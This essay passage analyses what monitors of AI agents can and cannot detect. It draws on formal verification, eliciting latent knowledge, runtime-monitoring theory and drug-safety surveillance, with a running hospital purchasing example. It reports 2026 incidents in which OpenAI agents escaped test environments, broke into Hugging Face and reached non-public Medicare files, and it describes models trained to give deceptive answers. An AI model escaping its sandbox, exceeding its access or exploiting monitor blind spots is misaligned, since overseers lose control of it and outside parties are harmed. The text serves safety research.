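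A further objection is that biology, markets and societies are too complicated to model. Dickson considers a proposal for DNA-making machines that are proven unable to produce anything harmful. In 2022, researchers simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. One reply to Dickson is that the real proposals are narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues, for instance, suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. This is far more feasible because the machine only has to compare sequences, but the guarantee covers only the pathogens on the list.

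Dalrymple and colleagues give a more ambitious reply. They argue that the worst scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to plan in. So if AI can be that dangerous, people should be able to build sufficiently accurate world models. This is a good argument about deliberate takeovers, but it doesn't apply to the shortage, which nobody planned. An agent can accidentally cause an effect in a market too complicated for anyone to predict.

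They also say that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so people can argue about them. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used program for testing software, thinks this only moves the problem, since the developer must then persuade people that the model matches reality. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he would rather the developer spent the time asking directly what might go wrong. He also says that current AI models are far too large to verify. That objection matters less here, because a guaranteed safe design can check each proposed plan without proving anything about the network that produced it.

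Writing the specification may be the hardest part. "No advice harms the user" is harder to specify than "no hospital has less than three days' supply". A simpler substitute may stop working when an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, a hospital could satisfy the three-day rule with expired supplies. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches also need a definition of acceptable behaviour, and that AI systems could help by finding cases where two draft specifications disagree. This might reveal the problem with expired supplies, but only if one of the drafts mentions storage. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would specify that an AI must not exploit human psychology. It isn't clear that more rules or more computing power would solve that problem.

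### What Safeguarded AI has shown

The largest attempt to build these tools is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since 2024. David Dalrymple, who designed the programme and was its first director, hoped to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to persuade governments to require a "gatekeeper" that checks what powerful AI does.

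The plan changed as AI models improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he had cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained special AI systems to use the tools, because he now expected ordinary models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme then dropped a second round of funding for physical applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had also disproved the hope that high-risk AI might never become openly available, which weakens the case for any gatekeeper that developers can avoid.

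Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves £18 million into tools for modelling and proof and focuses first on cybersecurity. She considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. An earlier American programme built software with mathematically verified components, including the core of an operating system. The software withstood sustained attack by testers, even aboard a helicopter that carried people. Such proofs used to take experts a lot of work, but AI may reduce it. Computers are also unusually easy to model because, unlike the hospital supply market, they were designed to follow rules.

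One of the programme's earlier projects deals with a problem similar to the purchasing agent's. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is testing AI tools with companies. In its account of the project, ARIA doesn't report an agent with a proven limit on its effects in a real market. The evidence so far is much stronger for guarantees about software than for guarantees about suppliers. Ammann lists how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity as an open question, and the programme ends in 2027.

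One type of specification in Ammann's plan would suit the hospital group. It limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. The baseline would again be the previous buyer, and someone would still have to identify the harmful outcome.

### A diamond and a camera

A team that cannot build its own world model might use the agent's. An agent that plans well must predict much about suppliers and hospitals, even if nobody can read those predictions directly. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that an AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful, and point out that checking the rule requires a reliable way to extract an AI's beliefs.

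*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates this problem with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of locks, cameras and robotic arms. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, published it in December 2021. The AI has learned to predict what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it chooses actions that lead to an image of the diamond in its place. But if a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the predicted image would still look perfect. To predict that image correctly, the AI may have to work out that the diamond has gone, so the information would exist somewhere inside it.

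The obvious solution is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions by reading the AI's internal calculations. People ask it "Is the diamond in the vault?" in thousands of cases where they know the answer, and reward it for being right. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The direct translator finds out what the AI has predicted about the diamond and reports that.
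- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera image and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever the camera is reliable, and people can be confident of the right answer only in those cases. Their answers differ when the picture is fake, and then only the direct translator is useful. Training on more cases where the camera is reliable doesn't distinguish between them.

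Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case, and found a possible counterexample to each method they considered. One method was to reward reporters that use less computation, since simulating a person takes a lot of it. But translating the AI's concepts might take even more if they are very different from ours. In early 2022 the center ran a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 for promising ideas, but no proposal solved the problem.

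Bengio and colleagues describe the same ambiguity. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so if they start out equally probable, they remain so after a million observations. The AI can apply the cautious rule without choosing between them. With a small enough α, both theories stay in the plausible set, and the AI can avoid tampering with the records if tampering is harmful under the first theory. For the vault, this would mean refusing any action after which the diamond might be missing under either interpretation, including some harmless actions.

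Suppose someone solved the problem and gave the hospital group a direct translator for its agent. Before approving the order, a staff member could ask, "Will any hospital go short because of this?" If the agent had predicted the closure, she would get a truthful answer, even though none of the three monitors measures other hospitals' stock. She would not have to rely on the agent's notes, which might omit the prediction. The translator therefore has an advantage over the verifier, which needs people to build the world model first.

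The translator couldn't reveal an effect that the agent had not predicted, such as the change in where nurses keep boxes. An honest "no" to a question about problems on the wards would mean only that the agent expected none. The agent might also have the facts it needs to predict an effect without having put them together. For example, it might have the size of the new packs from a catalogue and the size of the cupboards from a building plan, but never have compared them. A question about storage could prompt the comparison, so questions can sometimes lead to new predictions as well as reveal existing ones, but a person or another AI still has to ask.

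### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Researchers have since tried to extract the knowledge in language models from their activations, the numbers that a network computes while it processes text. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues turned each question into a pair of opposite statements. They searched the activations for a pattern that gave one statement a high probability and the other a low one, with the two adding up to about 1. The search used no labels showing which statements were true. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers, and it stayed accurate when a prompt encouraged the models to give wrong answers.

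Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that many features other than truth can satisfy the same consistency conditions. When they added one of two random words, such as "banana" or "shed", to the end of each statement, the method often learned to tell which word was there. When they added a fictional character's opinion, it could learn that opinion. This is a version of the diamond problem in which the method can learn a character's belief instead of the human simulator's.

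A test by Alex Mallen and colleagues, also from 2023, was more encouraging. They trained models to answer correctly in most contexts but to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, simple formulas that read a model's activations, on contexts without Bob. In contexts with Bob, the activations still contained information about the right answer when the model gave the wrong one. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference in accuracy, by a standard measure, between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than any in its training.

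In the same year, Fabien Roger and colleagues built tasks that match the vault more closely. The tasks include several measurements of an outcome, such as sensor readings or software test results, and some examples in which the measurements look good only because something has tampered with them. The aim is to spot those examples without being told which they are. The team's methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the tasks but fell short of the best possible performance.

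In all of these experiments, the researchers could check the results against answers they already knew. The hospital group would need to know whether a probe works on predictions about other people's shelves, which the group can't see. It could test the probe on old orders whose effects somebody eventually measured, and hope that the new orders are similar enough. For effects that nobody ever measures, the group couldn't check the probe's answers.

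## What can be learned by watching the system

The hospital group can't see other hospitals' shelves, but it can record every email its agent reads, every order it places and every note it writes. A run is one recorded sequence of a system's observations and actions. In much of the monitoring of AI agents, software or people read runs, during the work or afterwards, and report when a stated condition holds.

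Computer scientists call a system's runs traces or executions, and they worked out decades ago which conditions a monitor can check by watching the system. The limits they found apply even to a monitor that never misreads anything, so more accurate monitors won't remove them.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an endless sequence of states. If a program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set of acceptable runs.

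A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as "the agent never places an order above £50,000". If a run violates the property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can make the run satisfy it. The bad thing doesn't have to be dangerous, so "the agent never writes to a supplier on a Sunday" is also a safety property.

A liveness property stipulates that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually answers this supplier". However long the agent has ignored the supplier, it could still answer tomorrow, so no unfinished run violates the property. (A footnote in the paper quotes Cicero: "While there's life there's hope.")

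In symbols, P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\, \forall \beta:\;\, \sigma_i\,\beta \notin P$$

and a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha\;\, \exists \beta:\;\, \alpha\,\beta \in P$$

Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run, α is any unfinished run and β is a continuation. The first formula means that every unacceptable run reaches some step i after which no continuation can make it acceptable. The second means that every unfinished run has some continuation that makes it acceptable.

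Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, the rule "the agent buys only from approved suppliers until the human buyer returns, and she does return" has a safety part, that the agent makes no unapproved purchase before she returns, and a liveness part, that she returns. If the agent buys from approved suppliers forever and she never returns, the run breaks the rule even though nothing bad happens at any particular moment.

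### What a monitor can prevent

Fifteen years later, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that can do only two things: observe a run step by step, and halt it. Firewalls are a familiar example. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor observes only this run, so the rule it enforces must judge each run separately.
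2. The monitor can't count on what the system will do next. If the run so far breaks the rule, the monitor must halt it, because the system might stop there without putting things right.
3. If the monitor is going to reject a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, because it forbids something that happens at an identifiable point and can't be undone.

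One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The hospital group could use it to protect patient records, and the monitor would only have to track whether the agent had opened a record.

Halting the agent can't make it answer a supplier, even when there is a deadline. Schneider points out that a deadline turns some liveness properties into safety properties, because "the agent answers within two days" is violated at a definite moment. But this only lets the monitor report the missed deadline. Later work therefore separates the steps a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor that can also add or suppress actions, such as by sending the overdue reply itself, can enforce more than safety properties.

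Schneider also shows that several monitors working together enforce all of their rules and nothing else. If the hospital group let its three monitors block orders, they would enforce the rules on price, delivery and fraud, and a fourth monitor would add one more rule. The group can also make a rule stricter than necessary, even to the point of halting the agent before its first action, since forbidding more runs never breaks a safety property.

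### When a finite record is enough

A monitor that can't prevent anything may still be useful if it eventually has something to report. In 2006, Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined which properties meet this condition. A property is monitorable if, at every point in every run, there is a possible finite continuation that would settle whether the run satisfies the property, regardless of what happens afterward.

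All safety properties are monitorable, since at any point either a violation is still possible and would settle the question, or no violation is possible and the question is already settled. "The supplier eventually replies" is also monitorable, because one reply settles it. But "every ward that runs out is eventually resupplied" is not monitorable. An empty ward may get its supplies tomorrow, and a ward with full shelves may run out next month and stay empty. Both answers always remain possible, so the monitor can never reach a verdict.

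A bound on effects avoids this problem because it covers a stated period. On 31 December, a complete record would show whether every ward that ran out this year had been resupplied by that date. Something else must therefore make effects difficult to bound.

### Conditions on several runs

Suppose the agent is bargaining with a supplier and must not reveal the most that the group would pay, which is £110 a box. It offers £96. Whether this reveals the maximum depends on what the agent would have offered if the maximum had been different. If it would still have offered £96, the supplier learns nothing about the maximum. If it always offers £14 less than the maximum, a supplier who knows this habit can work out the £110. The run is the same in both cases, so reading it more carefully can't show whether the offer revealed the maximum.

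In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call conditions of this kind hyperproperties. A property is a set of acceptable runs. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, so whether a system satisfies it depends on all the runs the system could produce. One example is noninterference, a form of secrecy in which every run with secret inputs must look the same to outsiders as some possible run without them.

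The other main example is average response time. "The average response in each run takes less than a second" is a condition on single runs. "The average response over all runs takes less than a second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

Forbidding more runs can break a hyperproperty, but never a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret digit, which is itself 0 or 1. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Restricting the system to the third option breaks this rule because it then outputs the secret every time, even though each remaining run was already possible. A monitor that blocks some runs could therefore make a system worse at keeping secrets.

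The four hospital groups whose agents each ordered 30% of one supplier's output have a similar problem. Each group's monitor records an agent that obeys its rule, and the excess appears only when somebody adds up the orders from all four runs. Clarkson and Schneider note that a condition on several systems can be treated as a hyperproperty of one combined system, but none of the hospital groups has the combined records.

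*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) includes methods for monitoring hyperproperties in its survey. In the bargaining example, a monitor could collect many runs and look for two whose inputs differ only in the secret maximum but whose offers also differ. If the agent's offers vary by chance, the group would have to compare many runs with each maximum. Finding a difference would be evidence of a leak, but finding none would not rule out a leak in a situation the group hadn't tried.

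### The missing baseline

A limit on an effect appears to be a condition of the same kind. This is an inference from the definitions, since checking the limit requires both the actual course of events and the baseline. Let h(r) be the number of days that the outside hospitals go without the product in a course of events r. To limit the agent's contribution to five days, the group needs

$$h(r) - h(r_0) \le 5$$

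where r is what happened and r₀ is what would have happened with the previous human buyer.

Suppose an unusually good monitor records the agent's whole run, the closure of the old supplier's line and all 30 days of empty shelves at the outside hospitals. If the line would have stayed open under the human buyer, h(r₀) is 0 and the agent's effect is 30 days. If the manager had privately decided to retire and would have closed the line that week anyway, h(r₀) is 30 and the effect is 0 days. The monitor's record is the same in both cases, so no method that uses only this record can give the right answer in both.

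This is harder than checking for secrecy because the group cannot rerun the month of the shortage with the human buyer in charge. To check for secrecy, it can rerun the bargaining agent with a different maximum as often as it likes.

To estimate the effect anyway, the monitor has to make an assumption about the baseline, which is sometimes easy. An agent that does nothing spends nothing, so compared with that baseline, the agent's effect on its own spending is the amount it spent. Estimating the saving of £4 a box requires a further assumption, that the old supplier would have kept its price at £100. Few people would dispute that if the contract fixed the price for the year.

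The group might assume that the wards would have gone on as before if the supplier hadn't changed. If nurses started taking more boxes per trip when the new packs arrived, the packs are a plausible cause. But the estimate is wrong if a new head nurse started in the same week. The group could also use similar hospitals that didn't change supplier in place of the missing baseline.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a way to produce some of the missing runs. OpenAI takes recorded conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue them from the same point. When the models are agents, another language model uses earlier records to imitate their tools' responses. The hospital group could replay the morning of the order 100 times with its new agent and 100 times with an older one. If the new agent moved the orders in 90 replays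 and the older one in five, the group would have good evidence that the two agents act differently.

The replays would be much weaker evidence about the shortage. A language model would write the old supplier's replies, so the group would learn only what that model predicts the manager would do. The simulation is a world model and has the same weaknesses as any other. OpenAI adds that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can show an agent that the situation is artificial and change how it behaves.

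The group can also avoid estimating the baseline by enforcing a stricter rule. Schneider notes that monitors meant to stop secrets from leaking do this by enforcing a condition on single runs that is strong enough to guarantee secrecy. The group could forbid its agent from taking away more than 10% of a supplier's business in a year. If suppliers always survive a loss of that size, any run that obeys the rule leaves the old supplier in business, and nobody has to work out what the human buyer would have done. But the amplification limit still applies, because somebody has to know that suppliers survive such a loss.

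### Different states with the same readings

The unusually good monitor could read the outside hospitals' shelves, but the group's real monitors can't. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots, describes precisely what monitors with such gaps can't detect. It uses the idea of observability, which Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. A system is observable if its outputs over time, together with its known inputs, are enough to determine its internal state. If two different states would produce identical outputs from now on, further watching can't tell them apart.

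The purchasing agent's surroundings can be reduced to two variables. The group has g boxes in stock, which its monitor counts every morning. Hospitals outside the group are short of s boxes, which the monitor doesn't measure. The group uses 200 boxes a day and receives 200, so its stock normally stays at 2,000. Suppose the shortage stays the same size, and that each day the outside hospitals borrow a fraction c of it from the group:

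$$g_{t+1} = g_t - c\,s_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t$$

The monitor then records the following:

| Fraction borrowed each day (c) | Outside shortage (s) | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0 | 400 boxes | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | None | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 400 boxes | 2,000 | 1,960 | 1,920 |

If nobody borrows, the readings are the same whether the outside hospitals are short of 400 boxes or none. If they borrow a tenth of the shortage each day, two readings are enough. The stock falls by 40, and 40 divided by 0.1 is 400. In general,

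$$s = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{c}$$

which works for any c except zero. So a monitor can reveal something it doesn't measure, as long as that thing influences something the monitor does measure and the team knows how.

The influence also has to be strong enough to notice. Suppose the group's daily use varies at random, with a standard deviation of 50 boxes. A fall of 40 on one day could easily be chance, but a week of daily readings is enough to distinguish an average fall of 40 from chance by the usual standard of two standard errors. If the outside hospitals borrow only a hundredth of the shortage each day, the average fall is four boxes and the same test takes 625 days.

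The team could also be wrong about the cause. A thief who takes 40 boxes a day produces the same readings as the outside shortage, so once the team admits that theft is possible, it can no longer infer the shortage from the stock count. Nor can it detect the nurses' private stock from the storeroom count, which falls by one whether a box goes to a patient or under a bed.

Better measurement can solve this problem without solving the baseline problem. If every hospital in the region shared its stock records, the group would know the size of the shortage but would still have to work out how much of it the agent had caused.

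### How quickly people noticed in 2026

Several incidents at OpenAI show how long it takes to notice misbehaviour. Agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Hugging Face noticed first and reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose models were responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). It published an account on 16 July. OpenAI's employees found clues in their logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, about a week after the break-in began.

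An OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool then raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The monitoring worked, but the response failed because the evaluation continued after the alert.

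The other incident took longer to notice. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past activity, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That was up to 55 days after the event, and OpenAI emailed the Australian agency another 29 days later, on 10 September. The agency checked that inbox once a day and took five more days to inform the national cybersecurity centre, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

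OpenAI set itself a faster standard in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern being raised. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. When a model reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment in September, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune.

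OpenAI also tested its expanded monitoring on a simulation of the July incident. It said the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the point when they had broken into Hugging Face.

The improvement from weeks to minutes is large and probably real, but the replay was the company's own test and used an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail. The September event is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what would happen, though it is only one event. Detection times also exclude undetected incidents. Until OpenAI's review in August, the Medicare incident would have been missing from any list of detection times. The August target has the same limitation, because the 30 minutes begin only when a concern surfaces.

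### Permitted actions with harmful effects

In all of these incidents, an agent did something it was not allowed to do. An agent that leaves its test environment breaks a rule at a definite moment, whatever it does next. "The agent never leaves the test environment" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so a monitor can detect a violation without any information about Hugging Face or Australian health statistics. If the harm can come about only through a forbidden action, a team watching the system doesn't have to predict the harm to catch it in time.

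The purchasing agent did not break any rules when it moved the orders, so a monitor that read every message within a second would not have flagged anything.

OpenAI's list of alignment failures it tests for would not have covered the order either. The list includes bypassing restrictions, misleading users, destroying or exposing data, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. All of these are bad behaviour by an agent, and the purchasing agent behaved well. OpenAI acknowledges that what it learns from monitoring depends on the tasks its models encounter and the failures its monitors can detect.

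The Medicare incident is partly a case of each. The research task was harmless, and it became an incident when the agent got past the portal's restrictions. The agent could also have caused trouble without accessing anything forbidden, by requesting so many public pages that the site slowed down for everyone else.

Once a team knows about a harmful effect, it can forbid the action that causes it. If the agent must ask the wards before changing the size of a box, for example, a monitor can report every order that skipped this step. Testers could also plant such orders to measure what share the monitor reports. They couldn't do this for an effect nobody had thought of, because they wouldn't know what to plant.

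Sometimes news of an unexpected effect gets back to the agent. The old supplier's manager might write, "Without your orders we will have to close the line." The group could have a monitor report any message in which someone outside the group says a decision has hurt them. The group wouldn't need to list the possible harms first, and the monitor might have warned it in time to keep some of its orders with the old supplier. But the outside hospitals don't know which buyer to complain to, and the nurses have no reason to email a purchasing agent about their cupboards.

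OpenAI's review in August suggests that stored runs can also be used to answer new questions about old events. If a nurse mentions in November that the boxes no longer fit the trolleys, the group can search the runs and within minutes find every order that changed the size of a pack, along with the dates, products and hospitals. Somebody will still have to visit the wards to find out what the nurses did next.

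## What can be learned by watching the world

A nurse who complains about the new boxes reports an outcome and leaves other people to find the cause. Monitoring can also start from outcomes. The hospital group, a regulator or a researcher can collect complaints, compare places that have the agent with places that don't, or scan many statistics for unexpected changes. None of these methods needs a list of hazards, so they could catch effects that the safety team never thought of, but tracing an outcome back to the agent is hard.

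### Reports of suspected side effects

Drug regulators have relied for about sixty years on doctors, patients and drug companies to report suspected side effects. The World Health Organization collects these reports from more than 100 countries in a database called VigiBase, which held over nine million by 2010.

Nobody can read nine million reports, so analysts look for drugs whose reports mention one kind of reaction unusually often. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which needs only four counts. With invented numbers, they might be:

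| | Reports of a heart attack | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The new drug | A = 40 | B = 960 |
| All other drugs | C = 1,000 | D = 99,000 |

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{A/B}{C/D} = \frac{AD}{BC} = \frac{40 \times 99{,}000}{960 \times 1{,}000} \approx 4.1$$

The odds that a report concerns a heart attack are about four times as high for the new drug as for the others. To check that this isn't chance, analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval, for which *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* gives the formula

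$$e^{\,\ln(\text{ROR}) \,\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D}}$$

The interval here runs from 3.0 to 5.7. Because the lower end is above 1, the analysts have a signal, which is a reason to investigate the drug but not proof that it causes heart attacks.

The reports don't show how many people took the new drug, or how many of them would have had a heart attack anyway, so the other drugs stand in for the missing baseline. Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* that, without those numbers, the ratio doesn't measure risk. They add that publicity changes what people report. If a newspaper story prompts doctors to report 120 old heart attacks, A rises to 160 and the ratio to 16.5, although nobody else has fallen ill. Some signals are false. Early analyses linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to the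 nerve disease ALS, but later studies found no increased risk.

Most side effects never enter the database. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Severe reactions can go unreported too. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is hard to overlook, yet *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme.

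### The case of Vioxx

Reports work especially badly when the side effect is a common illness. Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, came onto the market in 1999, and more than 80 million people used it. In June 2000 US regulators received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on an older painkiller, naproxen. Either drug could have caused the difference, and people first supposed that naproxen protected the heart. A later trial against a placebo showed that rofecoxib raised the risk. The manufacturer, Merck, withdrew the drug in September 2004.

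In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what analysts could have known at the time. In late 2003, VigiBase received its first report naming the painkiller rofecoxib as the suspected cause of a heart attack. A measure related to the odds ratio crossed the usual threshold for a signal in the last quarter of 2004, just after the withdrawal. VigiBase eventually held 2,422 such reports. In 93% of them, the heart attack happened before the withdrawal but was reported afterwards. Many people with arthritis have heart attacks without taking rofecoxib, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame the drug.

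Patadia and colleagues also searched health records from a population of 30 million people in four European countries, where doctors record a heart attack whether or not they suspect a drug. By the third quarter of 2000, the records showed heart attacks at 4.5 times the normal rate among people taking rofecoxib, four years before the reports gave a signal. The 4.5 figure is probably too high. The method didn't correct for other differences between people who took the drug and people who didn't, and the placebo trial later found about 1.9 times the risk of cardiovascular events.

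In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by comparing patients with themselves. They checked whether British patients who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure had been using rofecoxib in the three months before the event and in earlier three-month periods. Anything that stays the same about a person, such as their genes, cancels out. This method could detect the danger two years after launch, whereas comparing patients with other patients took three. But self-comparison exaggerates the risk while more and more people are starting a drug.

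In both studies, each patient's prescriptions and heart attacks were in the same records, but in the hospital group's case, nobody holds a file that contains both the agent's orders and the neighbours' stock.

### AI incident databases

The nearest equivalents of VigiBase for AI are built mostly from news stories. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors sort them into incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses language models to sort articles. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, many of them duplicates.

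They describe six things that must happen before a harm appears in such a database:

1. Somebody can detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognises that an AI system was involved.
3. Somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

The shortage at the outside hospitals passes the first step but fails the second. The change to the nurses' boxes may not pass the first, because people on the wards might not consider it a harm.

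Mengesha and colleagues also estimated how much the databases miss. They looked at how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. Most described a single case or a safety test, but two covered many cases, which brought the total to between 10,000 and 110,000. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of total chatbot use to put the real number at about 4 million conversations, at least 36 times the database's total. This estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

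The trend in incident counts is misleading too. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The estimated number of bad conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from 4 million to 12 million. On these estimates, the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. A rising count of incidents can mean that AI is doing more harm per use, that people are using it more, or that journalists are paying more attention. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that growing under-reporting probably outweighs the extra attention, because failures that made the news when AI was new become routine.

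Some harms will almost never be entered in an incident database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents that involved children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that someone could report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, adds that incident records over-represent large, English-speaking companies because they rely on the media. If a hospital supplier closed one production line, it would be unlikely to make the news as an AI story.

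Governments have begun to require reports of AI incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and that under a draft of the accompanying code they would include the chain of events that led to each one. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the duty to report falls on providers and not on organisations that only use the model, and the authorities don't have to publish the reports. Most countries have less in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

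Mandatory reporting doesn't help if the person who could report doesn't know that an AI was involved. The group could publish which products its agent buys and when it changes supplier, and give neighbouring hospitals an address to write to. A pharmacist with empty shelves could then check that information. Unlike a statistic, a reporting form also lets people write down things nobody asked about. A nurse can type "the new boxes don't fit the trolley" even if the group has never measured a box.

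### Hospitals with and without the agent

When an agent makes a common problem slightly more common, people can't tell which cases it caused. The hospital group can still look for an increase by comparing hospitals. Suppose it gives the agent to ten randomly chosen hospitals and keeps human buyers at the other ten for six months before extending the agent to them. During those six months, the second ten hospitals provide the baseline. AI companies can do the same by withholding a new feature from some users or releasing it in stages.

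Ten hospitals may differ from another ten even when chance decides which is which, so it helps to compare changes instead of levels. Economists call this difference-in-differences. With invented figures for operations postponed because supplies were missing:

| Postponed per 1,000 operations | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with the agent | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Hospitals with the human buyer | 12 | 13 | +1 |

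Something, perhaps a bad winter, made postponements more common everywhere. Subtracting that increase leaves an estimated effect of three postponements per 1,000 operations. The estimate assumes that, without the agent, the postponement rate at the first ten hospitals would have risen by as much as it did at the second ten.

This method measures an effect against a baseline without requiring anyone to know how the agent caused it. If nurses' private stocks lead to more postponements, the comparison can detect the increase even if nobody knows about the stocks. But all the hospitals must record the outcome in the same way. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes extending the monitoring of medical AI to patients' health, and warns that data locked up in separate organisations may prevent this.

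Small effects also need a great deal of data. If p is the normal rate of an event and δ the change to detect, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The 16 comes from the conventions of allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Together they require δ to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, which is √(2p(1−p)/n). Solving for n gives a formula with the coefficient 2 × 2.8², or about 16.

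Suppose 1% of operations are normally postponed and the agent raises this to 1.1%. Then

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.001^2} \approx 158{,}000$$

If each hospital performs 10,000 operations a year, ten hospitals need about 19 months to collect enough data, and the agent causes about 158 postponements in that time. Detecting a rise of a full percentage point would take only about 1,600 operations, or roughly a week's work. These figures also assume that postponements are independent. If each missed delivery postponed ten operations, the hospitals would need ten times as much data, which would take nearly 16 years to collect.

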